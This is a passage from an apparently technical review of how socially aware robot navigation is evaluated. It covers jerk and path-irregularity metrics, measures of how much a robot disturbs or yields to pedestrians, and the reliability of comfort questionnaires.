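with higher values for less smooth movements. (Balasubramanian and colleagues print the exponent of the duration as 5, but the units cancel only if it is 3.) They warn that this version is very sensitive to measurement noise, and recommend a measure based on the frequencies in the speed profile.

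The recording rate affects jerk too, because programs calculate jerk by differencing the positions three times. For the detour's sharp corner, the average squared jerk would be about sixteen times higher at 25 steps per second than at 10. The effect would be smaller for real robots, which turn less sharply, but two laboratories would still need to record and filter positions the same way before comparing their results.

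### From smooth to acceptable

The argument for treating smoothness as a social quality is roughly that people walk smoothly, so a robot that moves smoothly looks natural, and people accept robots that look natural. Guzzi and colleagues come close to stating this explicitly. They call a robot "human-friendly" if people find its behaviour acceptable, and say that trajectories similar to a person's can ensure this.

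The assumption that people walk smoothly is only partly true. Wang and colleagues assume that human trajectories have close to the minimum possible jerk, but the evidence Balasubramanian and colleagues describe for that model comes from arm-reaching movements. Guzzi and colleagues have better grounds for the assumption, since their pedestrian model had closely matched how people walked in large controlled experiments, but they also note that people in crowds routinely bump into each other. Some tasks also require interruptions however skilled the person is, so Balasubramanian and colleagues say that one cannot simply compare the smoothness of two different tasks. For example, someone crossing a busy station has to stop and sidestep more often than someone walking down an empty corridor.

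The link between smoothness and naturalness is stronger, at least for motion that is far from smooth. Karwowski and colleagues define natural motion as motion that people don't perceive as odd, and say robots should avoid erratic movement, moving back and forth, and turning on the spot. Guillén Ruiz, Calderita and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Smoothness as a Factor for Efficient and Socially Accepted Robot Motion*, showed people videos of a simulated robot taking different paths through the same rooms. Saw-toothed paths left viewers unsure what the robot was doing and seemed odd with people in the room. Viewers found smooth curves the easiest to anticipate. Only 46 people rated the first room, and only 14 rated the last.

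The same videos are evidence against the claim that people accept robots that look natural. In one, the robot drove straight between two people who were facing each other. Viewers understood what it was doing and thought a person would do the same, but found it annoying. In another, the robot went around the two people with right-angled turns and scored well on taking them into account, apparently because it stayed farther away. One viewer thought such a path might be unnatural for a person but suited a robot. Guillén Ruiz and colleagues concluded that robots should follow social rules more strictly than people do. The two paths differed in distance from the people as well as in smoothness, so we can't tell from the ratings how much each mattered.

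Guzzi and colleagues also copied pedestrians only in part. Under the pedestrian rule, robots passed people as closely as the safety margin allowed, even when there was room to keep farther away. The researchers thought this was unsuitable for a robot and added a wider "social margin". They used simulated people in their crowd experiments and left it to later work to test whether real people would accept the trajectories.

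They also expected human-like motion to make the robot's destination legible, but knowing the destination is not always reassuring. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people meet a robot in a hallway. When the robot moved to signal its destination, participants reported more discomfort, and some felt that it was ignoring them or about to bump into them. Robots that signalled which side they would pass on, and adapted to the person, did better. People in a hallway probably care more about whether a robot will get out of their way than about where it is going.

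### Yielding and hesitation

Stratton and colleagues compared five methods a robot could use to predict where people would go, including one in which it didn't detect people at all. Eighty participants, working in pairs, built towers of blocks in a space 3.5 m square while the robot drove between the workstations at up to 0.3 m/s. When the robot didn't detect people, it had the lowest path irregularity of the five methods and reached the most goals per second. When it assumed that people would stay where they were, it moved cautiously and had the highest irregularity.

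Participants were more uncomfortable with the robot that ignored them than with one that used a learned model of human motion. But the robot that ignored people did no worse than one of the other methods, and some participants found it more predictable. At the French site, participants were more uncomfortable when the robot moved faster and more directly, but this was not clear at the American site. Stratton and colleagues left out the steps in which the robot turned on the spot toward its next goal, which is reasonable because it had to turn, but participants still saw those turns.

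Courtesy often requires a less direct path. The detour in the table is one a robot might take to pass a metre away from someone standing halfway along its route. Beyond about that distance, extra room doesn't make people more comfortable. The detour has an average angle of 0.14 rad, compared with zero for driving straight at the person. In *Remember me*, a study of an industrial robot, some participants liked how smoothly the robot moved, and some liked that it stopped or changed direction when it detected people. A metric that penalises turning and jerk would score the robot well for moving smoothly but badly for stopping or changing direction.

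Waiting for someone can affect the score a lot or not at all. If the robot stops on its line, still facing the goal, the heading measures don't change. Suppose instead that, on a trip that would otherwise take ten seconds, it turns into a side passage and waits there for five seconds at right angles to its goal. The wait alone adds about 0.5 rad to the average angle, more than three times the score for the whole detour. The formula in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* is undefined for those five seconds because it divides by the robot's speed, which is zero.

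Balasubramanian and colleagues distinguish interruptions caused by poor control from those that the task requires. A robot may stop because its controller keeps switching between actions or because a child has run in front of it, and the two stops can look identical in its trajectory. A program would need the positions of nearby people to distinguish the two stops, and even then it might sometimes fail.

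The definition of "heading" also affects how much turning is measured. The robot in *Remember me* could slide in any direction without turning first. Some participants who noticed this found it efficient, while others found it unpredictable and irritating. A sideways slide involves no turning if a program takes the heading from the way the robot's body points, but it can count as a sharp turn if the program uses the direction of travel.

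### Using the metrics for diagnosis

Biswas and colleagues describe path irregularity and path efficiency only as sanity checks for large detours and frequent zigzags. That use is easier to defend than scoring social behaviour with them. In the reciprocal dance that Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe, each of the robot's corrections adds to its cumulative heading change. Viewers in Guillén Ruiz and colleagues' study did notice zigzags, and power use is another reason to avoid them. The team's real robot drew 3.76 W on a straight path, 5.45 W on a shallow saw-toothed one and 10.12 W on one with right-angled turns.

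Jerk separated the controllers in *SocNavBench* much more clearly than path irregularity did:

| Controller | Average jerk | Collisions with pedestrians | Path length relative to a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Forces | 2.70 m/s³ | 1 | 1.15 |
| ORCA | 6.28 m/s³ | 15 | 1.17 |
| SA-CADRL | 31.68 m/s³ | 40 | 1.04 |
| Baseline that ignored pedestrians | 180.86 m/s³ | 64 | 1.05 |

The jerkier the controller, the more often it hit someone, and the two with the most direct paths had the most collisions. This is some evidence that jerk can indicate a controller that reacts too late. But there were only four controllers, jerk varied enormously within each, and the replayed pedestrians couldn't step aside as real ones would. Stratton and colleagues say the connection between metrics like these and people's impressions is still being investigated. They also calculate path irregularity for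 the people, to measure how far the robot diverts them.

An engineer can learn more from these metrics by splitting each run according to whether anyone was nearby. Needless turning when nobody is within several metres can't be courtesy, so it probably points to a fault in the controller or the sensors. When people are close, the engineer can watch the recording at the steps with the most turning or jerk and judge whether the robot was giving way or dithering.

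## Disturbance of other people and who gives way

Disturbance is the change a robot causes in how people move. If a robot drives straight at someone who jumps out of the way, the robot's path is still direct and smooth, and the jump shows up only in the person's path. The easiest way to look for disturbance is therefore to apply the measures for robots' paths to people's paths.

Goyal and colleagues use two measures of how much a robot disturbs people. Human path irregularity is the amount of needless turning per metre of a person's path. Human average acceleration is the average size of the person's acceleration over a trial. They interpret a high value as a sign that the robot forced more changes of speed and so caused more discomfort. Stratton and colleagues calculate both measures, along with the rate at which people reach their destinations.

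Average acceleration can fall when a person has to wait longer. Suppose a person walking 6 m at 1 m/s stops halfway to let a robot through, taking half a second to stop and half a second to return to full speed. The changes in speed add up to 2 m/s. If the person waits 1.5 seconds, the walk takes 8 seconds and the average acceleration is 0.25 m/s². If the person waits 9.5 seconds, the walk takes 16 seconds and the average is 0.125 m/s². The longer delay gets the better score, and path irregularity is zero in both cases, so researchers also need to report walking time or speed.

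Researchers can measure disturbance directly by comparing people's walking speeds in the same place with and without the robot. Chen, Jiang and Guo (2018), in *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor*, had a robot move across a one-way stream of pedestrians. People walked more slowly on average when the robot was there, and the faster it moved, the slower they walked. This kind of comparison gives an average for a crowd, but it can't show how much the robot disturbed one person in one run, because nobody can replay that moment without the robot.

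### What the person would have done otherwise

Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SACSoN*, a method for training robots to be unobtrusive, estimate the missing half of the comparison with a model. They define disturbance as the difference between how a person moves and how the same person would have moved if the robot had not intruded. Their model takes the recent paths of the person and the robot, together with the robot's planned path, and predicts the person's next eight positions. The program runs it twice, once with the robot's actual plan and once with the robot stopping where it is to give way. The disturbance is the average squared distance between the two predictions:

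$$J_{cp} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{h}^{gw}_i - \hat{h}_i \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{h}_i$ is the person's predicted position at step $i$ if the robot carries out its plan, $\hat{h}^{gw}_i$ is the predicted position if the robot gives way, and $N$ is the number of steps. If the two predictions are identical for the first two steps, 10 cm apart at the third, 20 cm apart at the fourth, and 30 cm apart at the last four, the disturbance is 0.41/8, or about 0.05 m².

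The result depends on using a stationary robot as the comparison. If the robot has stopped in the middle of a narrow corridor and plans to stay there, the two predictions are the same and the disturbance is zero, even though the person has to squeeze past. Hirose and colleagues mention an absent robot as an alternative but chose the stationary one because it was simpler. Comparing with an absent robot would count the squeeze as disturbance, but that comparison would be harder to learn from their data because a robot's sensors recorded all of it.

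The researchers collected those data over 75 hours in university offices, with more than 4,000 encounters. For half of the dataset, the robot used a controller that sought people out. The researchers trained a new controller to keep the predicted disturbance low. In 15 test runs, the robot hit pedestrians once with the new controller and 20 times with an older one, and it spent 58 seconds in people's personal space rather than 85. Seventeen people who walked around the robot rated the new controller higher on all four questions. But the new controller was also penalized for entering personal space, and the researchers did not test the two penalties separately, so people may have liked the extra distance more than the freedom to walk as they intended.

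Other researchers have faced the same difficulty. *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking* (2024) fits a model of how robots divert pedestrians, then reports that a newly trained controller diverts simulated pedestrians less than its competitors in most scenarios. The fitted model controls the pedestrians in training and testing, so the result applies to real people only to the extent that the model describes them accurately. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation Robots* (2026) describes videos in which researchers altered a robot's path after recording. They left the people's movements unchanged because they could not predict how the people would have responded to the new path.

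### Social work

Social work is a more common measure, and it needs no prediction of what people would have done. It comes from the social force model, which treats pedestrians as if forces pushed and pulled them. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, write the total force on pedestrian $i$ as

$$\vec{F}_i = \sum_j \vec{f}_{soc,ij} + \sum_k \vec{f}_{bnd,ik} + \vec{f}_{des,i}$$

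The first term is repulsion from each other pedestrian $j$, the second is repulsion from each wall or boundary $k$, and the third is attraction toward the destination. *Metrics vs Surveys* defines social work as

$$SW = W_r + \sum_i W_{p,i}$$

where $W_r$ adds up the sizes of the repulsive forces on the robot along its trajectory, from people and obstacles alike. $W_{p,i}$ adds up the sizes of the forces that the robot exerts on pedestrian $i$, as long as the two are within 5 m of each other. *HuNavSim* (2023), a simulator with 28 built-in metrics, includes several based on social forces. In *Navigating the Crowd* (2026), social work per step is one of only two measures of a controller's social behaviour.

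The name "social work" is misleading in two ways. Social work is only a sum of forces, whereas work in physics is force multiplied by distance moved. More importantly, the forces come from a formula based on positions and velocities, not from measurement, so social work is closer to a measure of exposure than of disturbance. Suppose the modelled force halves with every extra half metre. A person who stays on course 0.5 m from the robot then adds twice as much social work at that moment as one who has jumped back to 1 m. Jumping aside therefore improves the robot's score, just as it improves minimum distance.

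The robot's share of social work also includes repulsion from obstacles, so a robot that follows a wall through an empty building accumulates social work without meeting anyone. A controller that plans with the social force model, like the one in *Navigating the Crowd*, relies on the same assumptions as the metric used to score it. These shared assumptions would matter less if the forces matched people's experience, but social work correlates only weakly with human ratings.

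### Four head-on encounters

Social work adds the forces on the robot and people together, so it can't show which of them gave way. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, found that many common metrics have the same limitation. They simulated a robot and a human 20 m apart, each heading for the other's starting point. Each was either compliant or non-compliant. A compliant agent steered with the social force model, set to avoid others early and with plenty of room, while a non-compliant agent went straight ahead at constant speed. When neither yielded, the simulation let them pass through each other.

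| Measure | Neither yields | Only the human yields | Only the robot yields | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's average speed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Robot's maximum acceleration | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Robot's maximum jerk | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Clearing distance | 0 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Space violation rate | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Collision Index | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
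| Minimum time to collision | 0 | 3.63 | 3.63 | 4.79 |
| Projected path duration | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Conflict intensity | 10.26 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 3.89 |
| Responsibility (robot, human) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Five common metrics, from clearing distance to projected path duration, have the same values whether the human or the robot does all the yielding, because they describe the pair as a whole. For example, the distance from robot to human is also the distance from human to robot. Measures of the robot's own motion differ, but they give the better score to the robot that forces the human aside. That robot has no jerk, while the one that goes around the human has a maximum jerk of 0.88.

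Wenzel and Probst therefore propose two new metrics, both based on how closely the two would pass if they kept their present speed and direction. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the position of one relative to the other and $\mathbf{v}$ their relative velocity, the predicted distance at closest encounter is

$$pDCE = \frac{\lvert \mathbf{r} \times \mathbf{v} \rvert}{\lvert \mathbf{v} \rvert}$$

The conflict potential compares this distance with the sum of their radii, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

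$$CP = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{pDCE}{s_1 + s_2}\right)$$

It is 1 when they are heading for a direct hit and 0 when they are due to miss. Conflict intensity adds up the potential over the encounter:

$$I = \int CP(t)\, dt$$

Responsibility depends on what each party did to lower the potential. At every step, the program works out what the potential would have been if that party had kept its previous velocity, and credits it with the difference:

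$$R = \frac{1}{CP_0}\sum_t \left(CP_t^{\text{no change}} - CP_t\right)$$

$CP_0$ is the potential at the start. (The published formula is an integral and subtracts the other way around, which would give a negative score for yielding. The paper's text also swaps the two one-sided encounters at one point, but the table agrees with the definitions.)

Suppose a robot and a person, each with a radius of 0.5 m, start 20 m apart on the same line and approach each other at 1 m/s. The conflict potential is 1. After three seconds the robot turns by about five degrees, so the predicted distance rises to 0.6 m and the potential drops to 0.4. Two seconds later the person veers a little too, the predicted distance exceeds 1 m, and the potential drops to zero. The robot's responsibility is 0.6 and the person's is 0.4. The intensity is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.4, or 3.8.

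If the robot instead waits eight seconds, until the two are 4 m apart, it has to turn about 17 degrees for the same effect. If the person follows half a second later, the responsibilities for resolving the conflict are still 0.6 and 0.4, but the intensity, which reflects how long they left it unresolved, is 8.2.

Intensity is measured in seconds, which explains the figure of 10.26 when neither party yields. At a combined 2 m/s, the two take ten seconds to meet, and they are on a full collision course the whole time. The figure therefore depends on where the recording starts. If they had started 40 m apart, the intensity would have been about 20 for the same behaviour. *Responsibility and Engagement* (Probst, Wenzel and Dasi, 2025), a follow-up that also corrects the sign, deals with this by counting only the last 12 seconds before the closest encounter and weighting later moments more heavily.

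No one rated any of the four encounters. The responsibility scores for the one-sided encounters follow from the definition, since a party that never changes its velocity gets no credit. The simulation is good evidence that common metrics don't capture who yields, but it can't show whether, or how much, people mind yielding.

### Responsibility and blame

Yielding less is not always worse behaviour. Probst and colleagues simulated a robot approaching a slower walker, Alice, from behind. When the robot swung around her, Alice had a responsibility of zero, and nobody would blame her for not avoiding something she couldn't see. When Alice had to jump aside, the robot had a responsibility of zero, which the researchers call completely unacceptable. Because the score is zero in both cases, someone has to use the context to judge whether the behaviour was acceptable.

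When the robot and Alice avoided each other using the same algorithm, the robot's responsibility was 64 percent and Alice's was 35 percent. Probst and colleagues attribute this to the robot's higher speed, which increased the effect of its turns. So a slow robot may get a low score even if it turns as readily as the people around it.

Comparisons are easier to interpret when the situation stays the same. In another simulation, a robot met Alice and a second walker, Bob, who was slightly behind her. The robot's average responsibility was 57 percent when it went around the pair on the side where it met only Alice, 55 percent when it went around the other side, and 33 percent when it drove between them. This matched the researchers' ranking of the three routes. They also calculated each party's engagement, the share of a conflict that it creates or makes worse. The robot that drove between the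 walkers caused 56 percent of its conflict with Bob by swerving away from Alice and toward him.

In another experiment, a robot moved through a simulated crowd of 20 people 50 times with each of three controllers. Its median responsibility was zero when it ignored everyone, about 3 percent when it reacted only to things within a metre, and about 33 percent when it used the social force model. The order is sensible, but the simulated people also used the social force model, so the figures might differ in real crowds.

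Both metrics assume that each party would otherwise have kept a constant velocity. This is reasonable in an open hall, but a person following a bend in a corridor changes direction, and the program can misclassify this as giving way. Probst and colleagues say that the metrics work best in open spaces and that they still need to check them against recordings of people.

### Smoother movement and comfort

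Goyal and colleagues used a version of responsibility in their hallway experiment. Each of the 45 participants walked back and forth through a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a robot came the other way at up to 0.33 m/s. Every participant encountered the robot under five different controllers. One signalled the robot's destination, and another did not deliberately signal anything. The other three signalled the side on which the robot would pass. Of these, one picked a side at random and kept to it, one chose the side the person seemed less likely to take, and one, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever side was already emerging.

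The researchers also measured conflict-resolution time, which is how long before the closest encounter the predicted gap reached 0.8 m and stayed there. A longer time means the two settled how to pass earlier.

| Controller | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's responsibility | Competence (1 to 9) | Discomfort (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 0.23 | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 0.19 | 5.66 | 2.30 |
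| Fixed random side | 1.22 s | 0.18 | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No signalling | 0.28 s | 0.14 | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 0.09 | 4.62 | 3.09 |

People accelerated significantly less with all three side-signalling controllers than with no signalling. The irregularity of their paths did not differ detectably between controllers, so their motion was smoother only in that their velocity changed less. The robot did less than a quarter of the avoiding under every controller, though its low speed probably accounts for part of that.

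These results give only mixed support for treating human acceleration as a sign of discomfort. People accelerated most and were most uncomfortable with the destination-signalling robot. But they were about equally uncomfortable with Social Momentum and with no signalling (2.52 and 2.53), even though they moved more smoothly and settled the pass more than a second earlier with Social Momentum. They also rated Social Momentum as more competent. With the fixed random side, people moved more smoothly than with no signalling, but neither competence nor discomfort improved.

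The second study used 45 new participants, who listened to a spoken passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. They met only the Social Momentum, adaptive-side and no-signalling controllers. The task clearly distracted them, as they walked at 0.96 m/s, compared with 1.11 m/s in the first study, and reported about twice the mental demand. Acceleration was again significantly lower with Social Momentum than with no signalling, by about 0.19 m/s² for people walking at a medium speed. Conflict-resolution times were 2.35 seconds for Social Momentum, 1.78 for the adaptive side and 0.81 for no signalling. Yet the ratings did not differ significantly between controllers on any question.

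There is only weak evidence that distraction removed the benefit from people's impressions but not from their movements. When the researchers compared the two studies directly, they found no sign that distraction changed any controller's effect on any measure, including the ratings. Distracted people also gave more uniform ratings, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

The gaps between movement and comfort were larger when Stratton and colleagues had people build block towers in a constrained workspace and compared five ways for a robot to predict their movements. People had the lowest average acceleration around the robot that didn't detect them at all, but they were more uncomfortable with it than with the robot that used a learned model of human motion. People moved more smoothly with the learned model than with two simpler methods, one that assumed they would stand still and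 one that assumed they would keep their current velocity, but discomfort was about the same with all three.

Prediction error, the average distance between people's predicted and actual positions, gave a similar result. The smaller the error, the less people accelerated, at both the French and the American site. The error was not significantly related to discomfort or to any of the six workload ratings. It was significantly related to how irregular people's paths were, but in opposite directions at the two sites.

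Movement and ratings did sometimes agree. One planner assumed that people would cooperate with the robot to avoid collisions. People took less direct paths with it than with any of the other four methods, and rated it less comfortable than the two simpler ones.

Participants at the American site moved more smoothly and directly than those at the French site and got more done, but they reported more discomfort. The American robot weighed about 25 kg, compared with 227 kg for the French one, and Stratton and colleagues think people found the lighter robot easier to ignore. People reached around it to get at their blocks, and it often got stuck near its goals, in their way. The responsibility scores, which are positive for moving away from a predicted collision and negative for moving toward one, are consistent with this explanation. At the American site, people averaged −0.041 in encounters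 with the robot, and the robot averaged 0.032. At the French site, people averaged 0.024 and the robot 0.183. The sites also had different populations, so the robot's size may not be the main cause of these differences.

### Unnoticed adjustments or the wrong measure

Smoother movement without better ratings has two plausible explanations, the first being that people adapt without noticing. Most pedestrians step around others all day and remember almost none of it, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people may respond to a robot's motion at the edge of their attention without forming an opinion about it. If so, the benefit is real, and measuring movement reveals it where a questionnaire can't.

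The other explanation is that acceleration misses what people care about, such as whether the robot seems to have noticed them or is standing where they need to be. Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, offer some evidence for this from a video game in which 56 people escaped from a hotel fire past four robots in a corridor. Players most liked robots that pulled over to let them through and least liked robots that headed down the middle to the exit. For half the players, the corridor had niches large enough for a robot. When the robots moved along the walls and left the niches empty, players felt more delayed, although nothing had blocked their path. Zhou and colleagues think that players expected the robots to use the niches to get out of the way. Real evacuees might be concerned with other things, but the result shows that people can feel delayed even when their trajectories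 contain no delay.

If people don't notice that they are adapting, moving more smoothly shouldn't change how comfortable they say they are. But in the constrained workspace, people moved most smoothly around the robot that ignored them and were more comfortable with another one. That favours the view that acceleration misses something, at least in close quarters where people have work to do. The flat ratings in the hallway fit either explanation, and also a third, that people answering questions on a phone didn't think much about the robot.

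Unnoticed disturbance can still matter. If a hospital robot delays a nurse by two seconds at each of a hundred encounters in a shift, the nurse loses more than three minutes and may never think to mention it on a questionnaire.

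## Questionnaires about comfort and the people who answer them

Questionnaires are still the usual way to measure comfort, although they miss delays that nobody noticed. The answers depend on how researchers word the questions, whom they ask and where each respondent was standing.

### The main instruments

Four of the common questionnaires come from research on robots in general. Godspeed, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009, has five scales for people's impressions of a robot. In the newer Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) and Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale (HRIES), people rate how well each word in a list describes the robot. The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS) covers people's views of robots as a whole, and researchers usually hand it out before the encounter.

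Other questions are specific to navigation. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (Pirk, Lee and colleagues, 2022) provides four or five statements for each of five encounters, such as meeting in a narrow doorway. Hirose and colleagues used a short set of ratings in *SELFI* (2024), a method for improving a robot's behaviour while it drives among people.

| Instrument | Built to measure | Sample items |
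|---|---|---|
| Godspeed | Human likeness, animacy, likeability, intelligence and perceived safety | Anxious or relaxed; unfriendly or friendly |
| RoSAS | Warmth, competence and discomfort | Capable; reliable; scary; awkward |
| HRIES | Sociability, agency, animacy and disturbance | Warm; trustworthy; creepy; weird |
| NARS | Prior attitudes to robots | "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot" |
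| Pirk and colleagues' statements | Behaviour in one particular encounter | "The robot obstructed my path" |
| Hirose and colleagues' ratings | Qualities of the robot's movement | Unobtrusiveness; friendliness; smoothness; foresight in avoiding people |

RoSAS, HRIES and NARS have the most published validation. Their developers grouped the items using factor analysis, which finds items that people tend to answer alike. RoSAS draws on Godspeed's items but has three groups instead of five.

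Chin-Chang Ho and Karl MacDorman, who proposed alternatives to the Godspeed scales in 2010, found strong correlations among several Godspeed scores, so the answers may partly reflect one general impression of the robot. According to *Towards a Unified Planner For Socially-Aware Navigation* (2018), standardised surveys like Godspeed also leave out some social aspects that matter when robots navigate. The later Perceived Social Intelligence scales cover 20 aspects of a robot's social ability, but most people would not want to rate that many after every run.

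None of these instruments quite measures how comfortable a person feels. Godspeed's perceived-safety scale comes closest, because people use it to rate whether they feel anxious or relaxed, agitated or calm, and quiescent or surprised. The last pair is an odd fit, since someone can be pleasantly surprised when a robot stops for them. People use RoSAS and HRIES to rate the robot instead, so their answers may miss the annoyance caused by a cleaning robot that keeps blocking a corridor but is neither creepy nor dangerous.

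Strong words in a questionnaire also make it hard to tell fairly well-behaved robots apart. In the first hallway study by Goyal and colleagues, average RoSAS discomfort scores for all five controllers fell between 2.3 and 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 9. In the virtual-reality study by Agrawal and colleagues, average disturbance on HRIES ranged from 1.9 to 2.9 out of 7. Most participants evidently thought words like "scary" hardly applied, so a real difference in comfort might barely change the score.

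Few questionnaires cover acceptability directly. *Human-centered Benchmarking for Socially-compliant Robot Navigation* (2022) selects 12 Godspeed questions and adds one of its own, answered from 1 ("I do not accept the agent's behavior") to 5 ("I accept the agent's behavior"). It argues that a direct question more reliably shows whether people accept the robot and is practical for large surveys. The addition seems sensible, though an engineer can't tell from a single low answer what to fix.

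Most of the statements in Pirk and colleagues' questionnaire describe what the robot did, such as "The robot slowed down and stopped to let me pass". Participants rate their agreement from 1 to 5 immediately after each run. *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation* (2023) reuses many of the statements and plots the average for each one separately. Pirk and colleagues tested two controllers in 20 head-on runs each. The average rating was 2.2 for a standard controller and 4.3 for one that had learned from 300 expert trajectories.

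But the instructions may have influenced these ratings. Before the head-on encounter, the researchers told participants that they expected the robot to yield. A low rating could therefore mean that the robot broke a rule in the instructions, whether or not the participant minded.

The evidence that different people give similar ratings is also weak. Three participants' overall average ratings for the head-on encounter were 2.5, 2.7 and 2.8, which Pirk and colleagues describe as good agreement between raters. But the same people averaged 3.4, 2.2 and 2.5 on whether it was clear what the robot wanted to do. Testing agreement also requires several people to rate the same run, and these participants rated only their own encounters.

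One participant went through the encounter 90 times, in three sets. The overall average barely changed between sets, from 2.5 to 2.4 to 2.6, but agreement with "The robot nearly collided with me" went from 2.0 to 1.0 to 3.0. Either the robot or the participant had changed, which no one could have detected from the overall average alone.

### Consistency and what it shows

Researchers usually check the reliability of a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer its items. For $k$ items,

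$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$ and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of people's total scores. If people who give one item a high rating also give the others high ratings, the totals vary much more than the separate items do, and alpha approaches 1. Many researchers treat 0.7 as the minimum.

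Suppose four people rate a robot on three words from 1 to 5:

| Person | Scary | Creepy | Weird | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Variance | 3.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 19.33 |

The item variances add up to 7.33, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 7.33/19.33), or 0.93. Suppose instead that A and B had answered 4 for "weird", C 1 and D 3. The four answers are the same but come from different people, so the item variances don't change. But the variance of the totals falls to 7.33, so alpha is zero.

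Alpha is calculated only from the numerical answers. If the three words had been "loud", "noisy" and "deafening", the same answers would still have given 0.93, and nobody would take that as evidence that the scale measured comfort. A high alpha is a sign that the items have something in common, but researchers need other evidence to find out what it is.

Agrawal and colleagues report an alpha of 0.915 for sociability and 0.91 for disturbance, and call both excellent. With four items per scale, these values correspond to an average correlation of roughly 0.7 between items, which is unsurprising for words as close in meaning as "scary", "creepy", "uncanny" and "weird".

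Alpha can also be high when a scale measures two different things. For example, a six-item scale might have three items about safety and three about friendliness, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and 0.3 between the groups. The average correlation is then 0.5, and alpha for items with equal variances is 6 × 0.5/(1 + 5 × 0.5), or 0.86. A researcher who checked only alpha would have no reason to split the scale.

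*Automatic Diary Generation System including Information on Joint Experiences* (2023), a study of a robot companion, uses a "Comfort" scale that includes "I feel safe around this robot" and "The robot looks friendly". A large humanoid robot with a smiling face might score high on friendliness and low on safety. Averaging the two scores would make it seem moderately comfortable to be around, which might not describe anyone's experience.

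Tired participants who answer without reading the items can raise alpha. If one person answers 2 to every item, another 3 and another 4, alpha is exactly 1. Researchers can make this easier to detect by including statements for which agreement is a bad sign, as Pirk and colleagues do with "The robot got in my way". Agrawal and colleagues chose one positive and one negative scale to guard against people who tend to agree with everything.

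To show that a scale measures comfort, researchers have to compare it with something else. For example, scores should fall when a robot passes at 40 cm instead of a metre, and people with low scores should be more likely to step away or ask for the robot to stop. *Metrics vs Surveys* offers a partial test of this kind. Its 70 raters gave significantly different scores to the three runs of each scenario, and scores also differed significantly between the runs that the researchers expected to be most and least socially compliant. However, the raters might have told the runs apart by how tidy the paths looked on screen.

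### Wording, answer formats and fatigue

Pirk and colleagues' questionnaire includes the statement that the robot "maintained a safe and comfortable distance at all times", which combines three claims. Someone who felt safe but crowded, or comfortable until the last second, cannot answer accurately. Splitting it into separate statements would solve the problem but lengthen the questionnaire.

Short ratings depend more on their definitions, which can change from one paper to the next. *Metrics vs Surveys* and the paper by Trepella and colleagues share some authors, and both credit their four ratings to Hirose and colleagues. *Metrics vs Surveys* defines friendliness as "the level of social disturbance of the robot", which taken literally would make the most disturbing robot the friendliest. Trepella and colleagues define it as compliance with expected social norms. They also replace unobtrusiveness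 with safety, which they define to cover collisions, near-collisions and intrusion into personal space. A robot that never nearly hits anyone but regularly passes people at 40 cm would be hard to rate for safety under this definition.

Trepella and colleagues average the four ratings into an overall score. In one crossing scenario, the most cautious controller had an unremarkable overall score of 3.15, even though it had the highest average for safety, 4.10 out of 5, and the lowest for naturalness, 1.30. Its robot took almost 23 seconds to reach the goal, about twice as long as with most of the other controllers.

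The meaning of "intrusive" varies just as much. *Understanding Engagement and Intrusiveness in Assistive Human-Robot Interaction Using Individual Traits* (2026) measures intrusiveness with four statements written for the study. Only one is about personal space, and the others are about interruptions, bad timing and respect for the person's autonomy. This definition is reasonable for a robot that talks to people, but a robot could score badly without coming within two metres of anyone.

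A question can also miss what people need to know. Goyal and colleagues had participants rate the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go". Their ratings did not differ significantly between controllers, even though people and the robot settled on how to pass each other much earlier with some controllers than with others. In a hallway, everyone can see that the robot is heading for the other end. A statement about which side the robot would pass on might have worked better.

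Most of these questionnaires use Likert items, which have a fixed set of answers, typically from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers usually number the answers and average them, which assumes that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* instead collected ratings for the dataset SocNavData2026 with a slider that ran from "extremely bad" (0) through "fair" (0.5) to "extremely good" (1). The researchers chose a slider because they considered sensitivity more important than repeatability.

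Suppose two passes both deserve a 4 on a five-point scale, but one is slightly better. With a slider, a rater can give them 0.70 and 0.78, but the same rater might also give the same pass 0.70 today and 0.78 tomorrow. Sliders therefore help most when researchers average many ratings, so that the random variation cancels out. Raters using this slider also judged the whole trajectory at once, so each had to decide how much comfort should count against efficiency.

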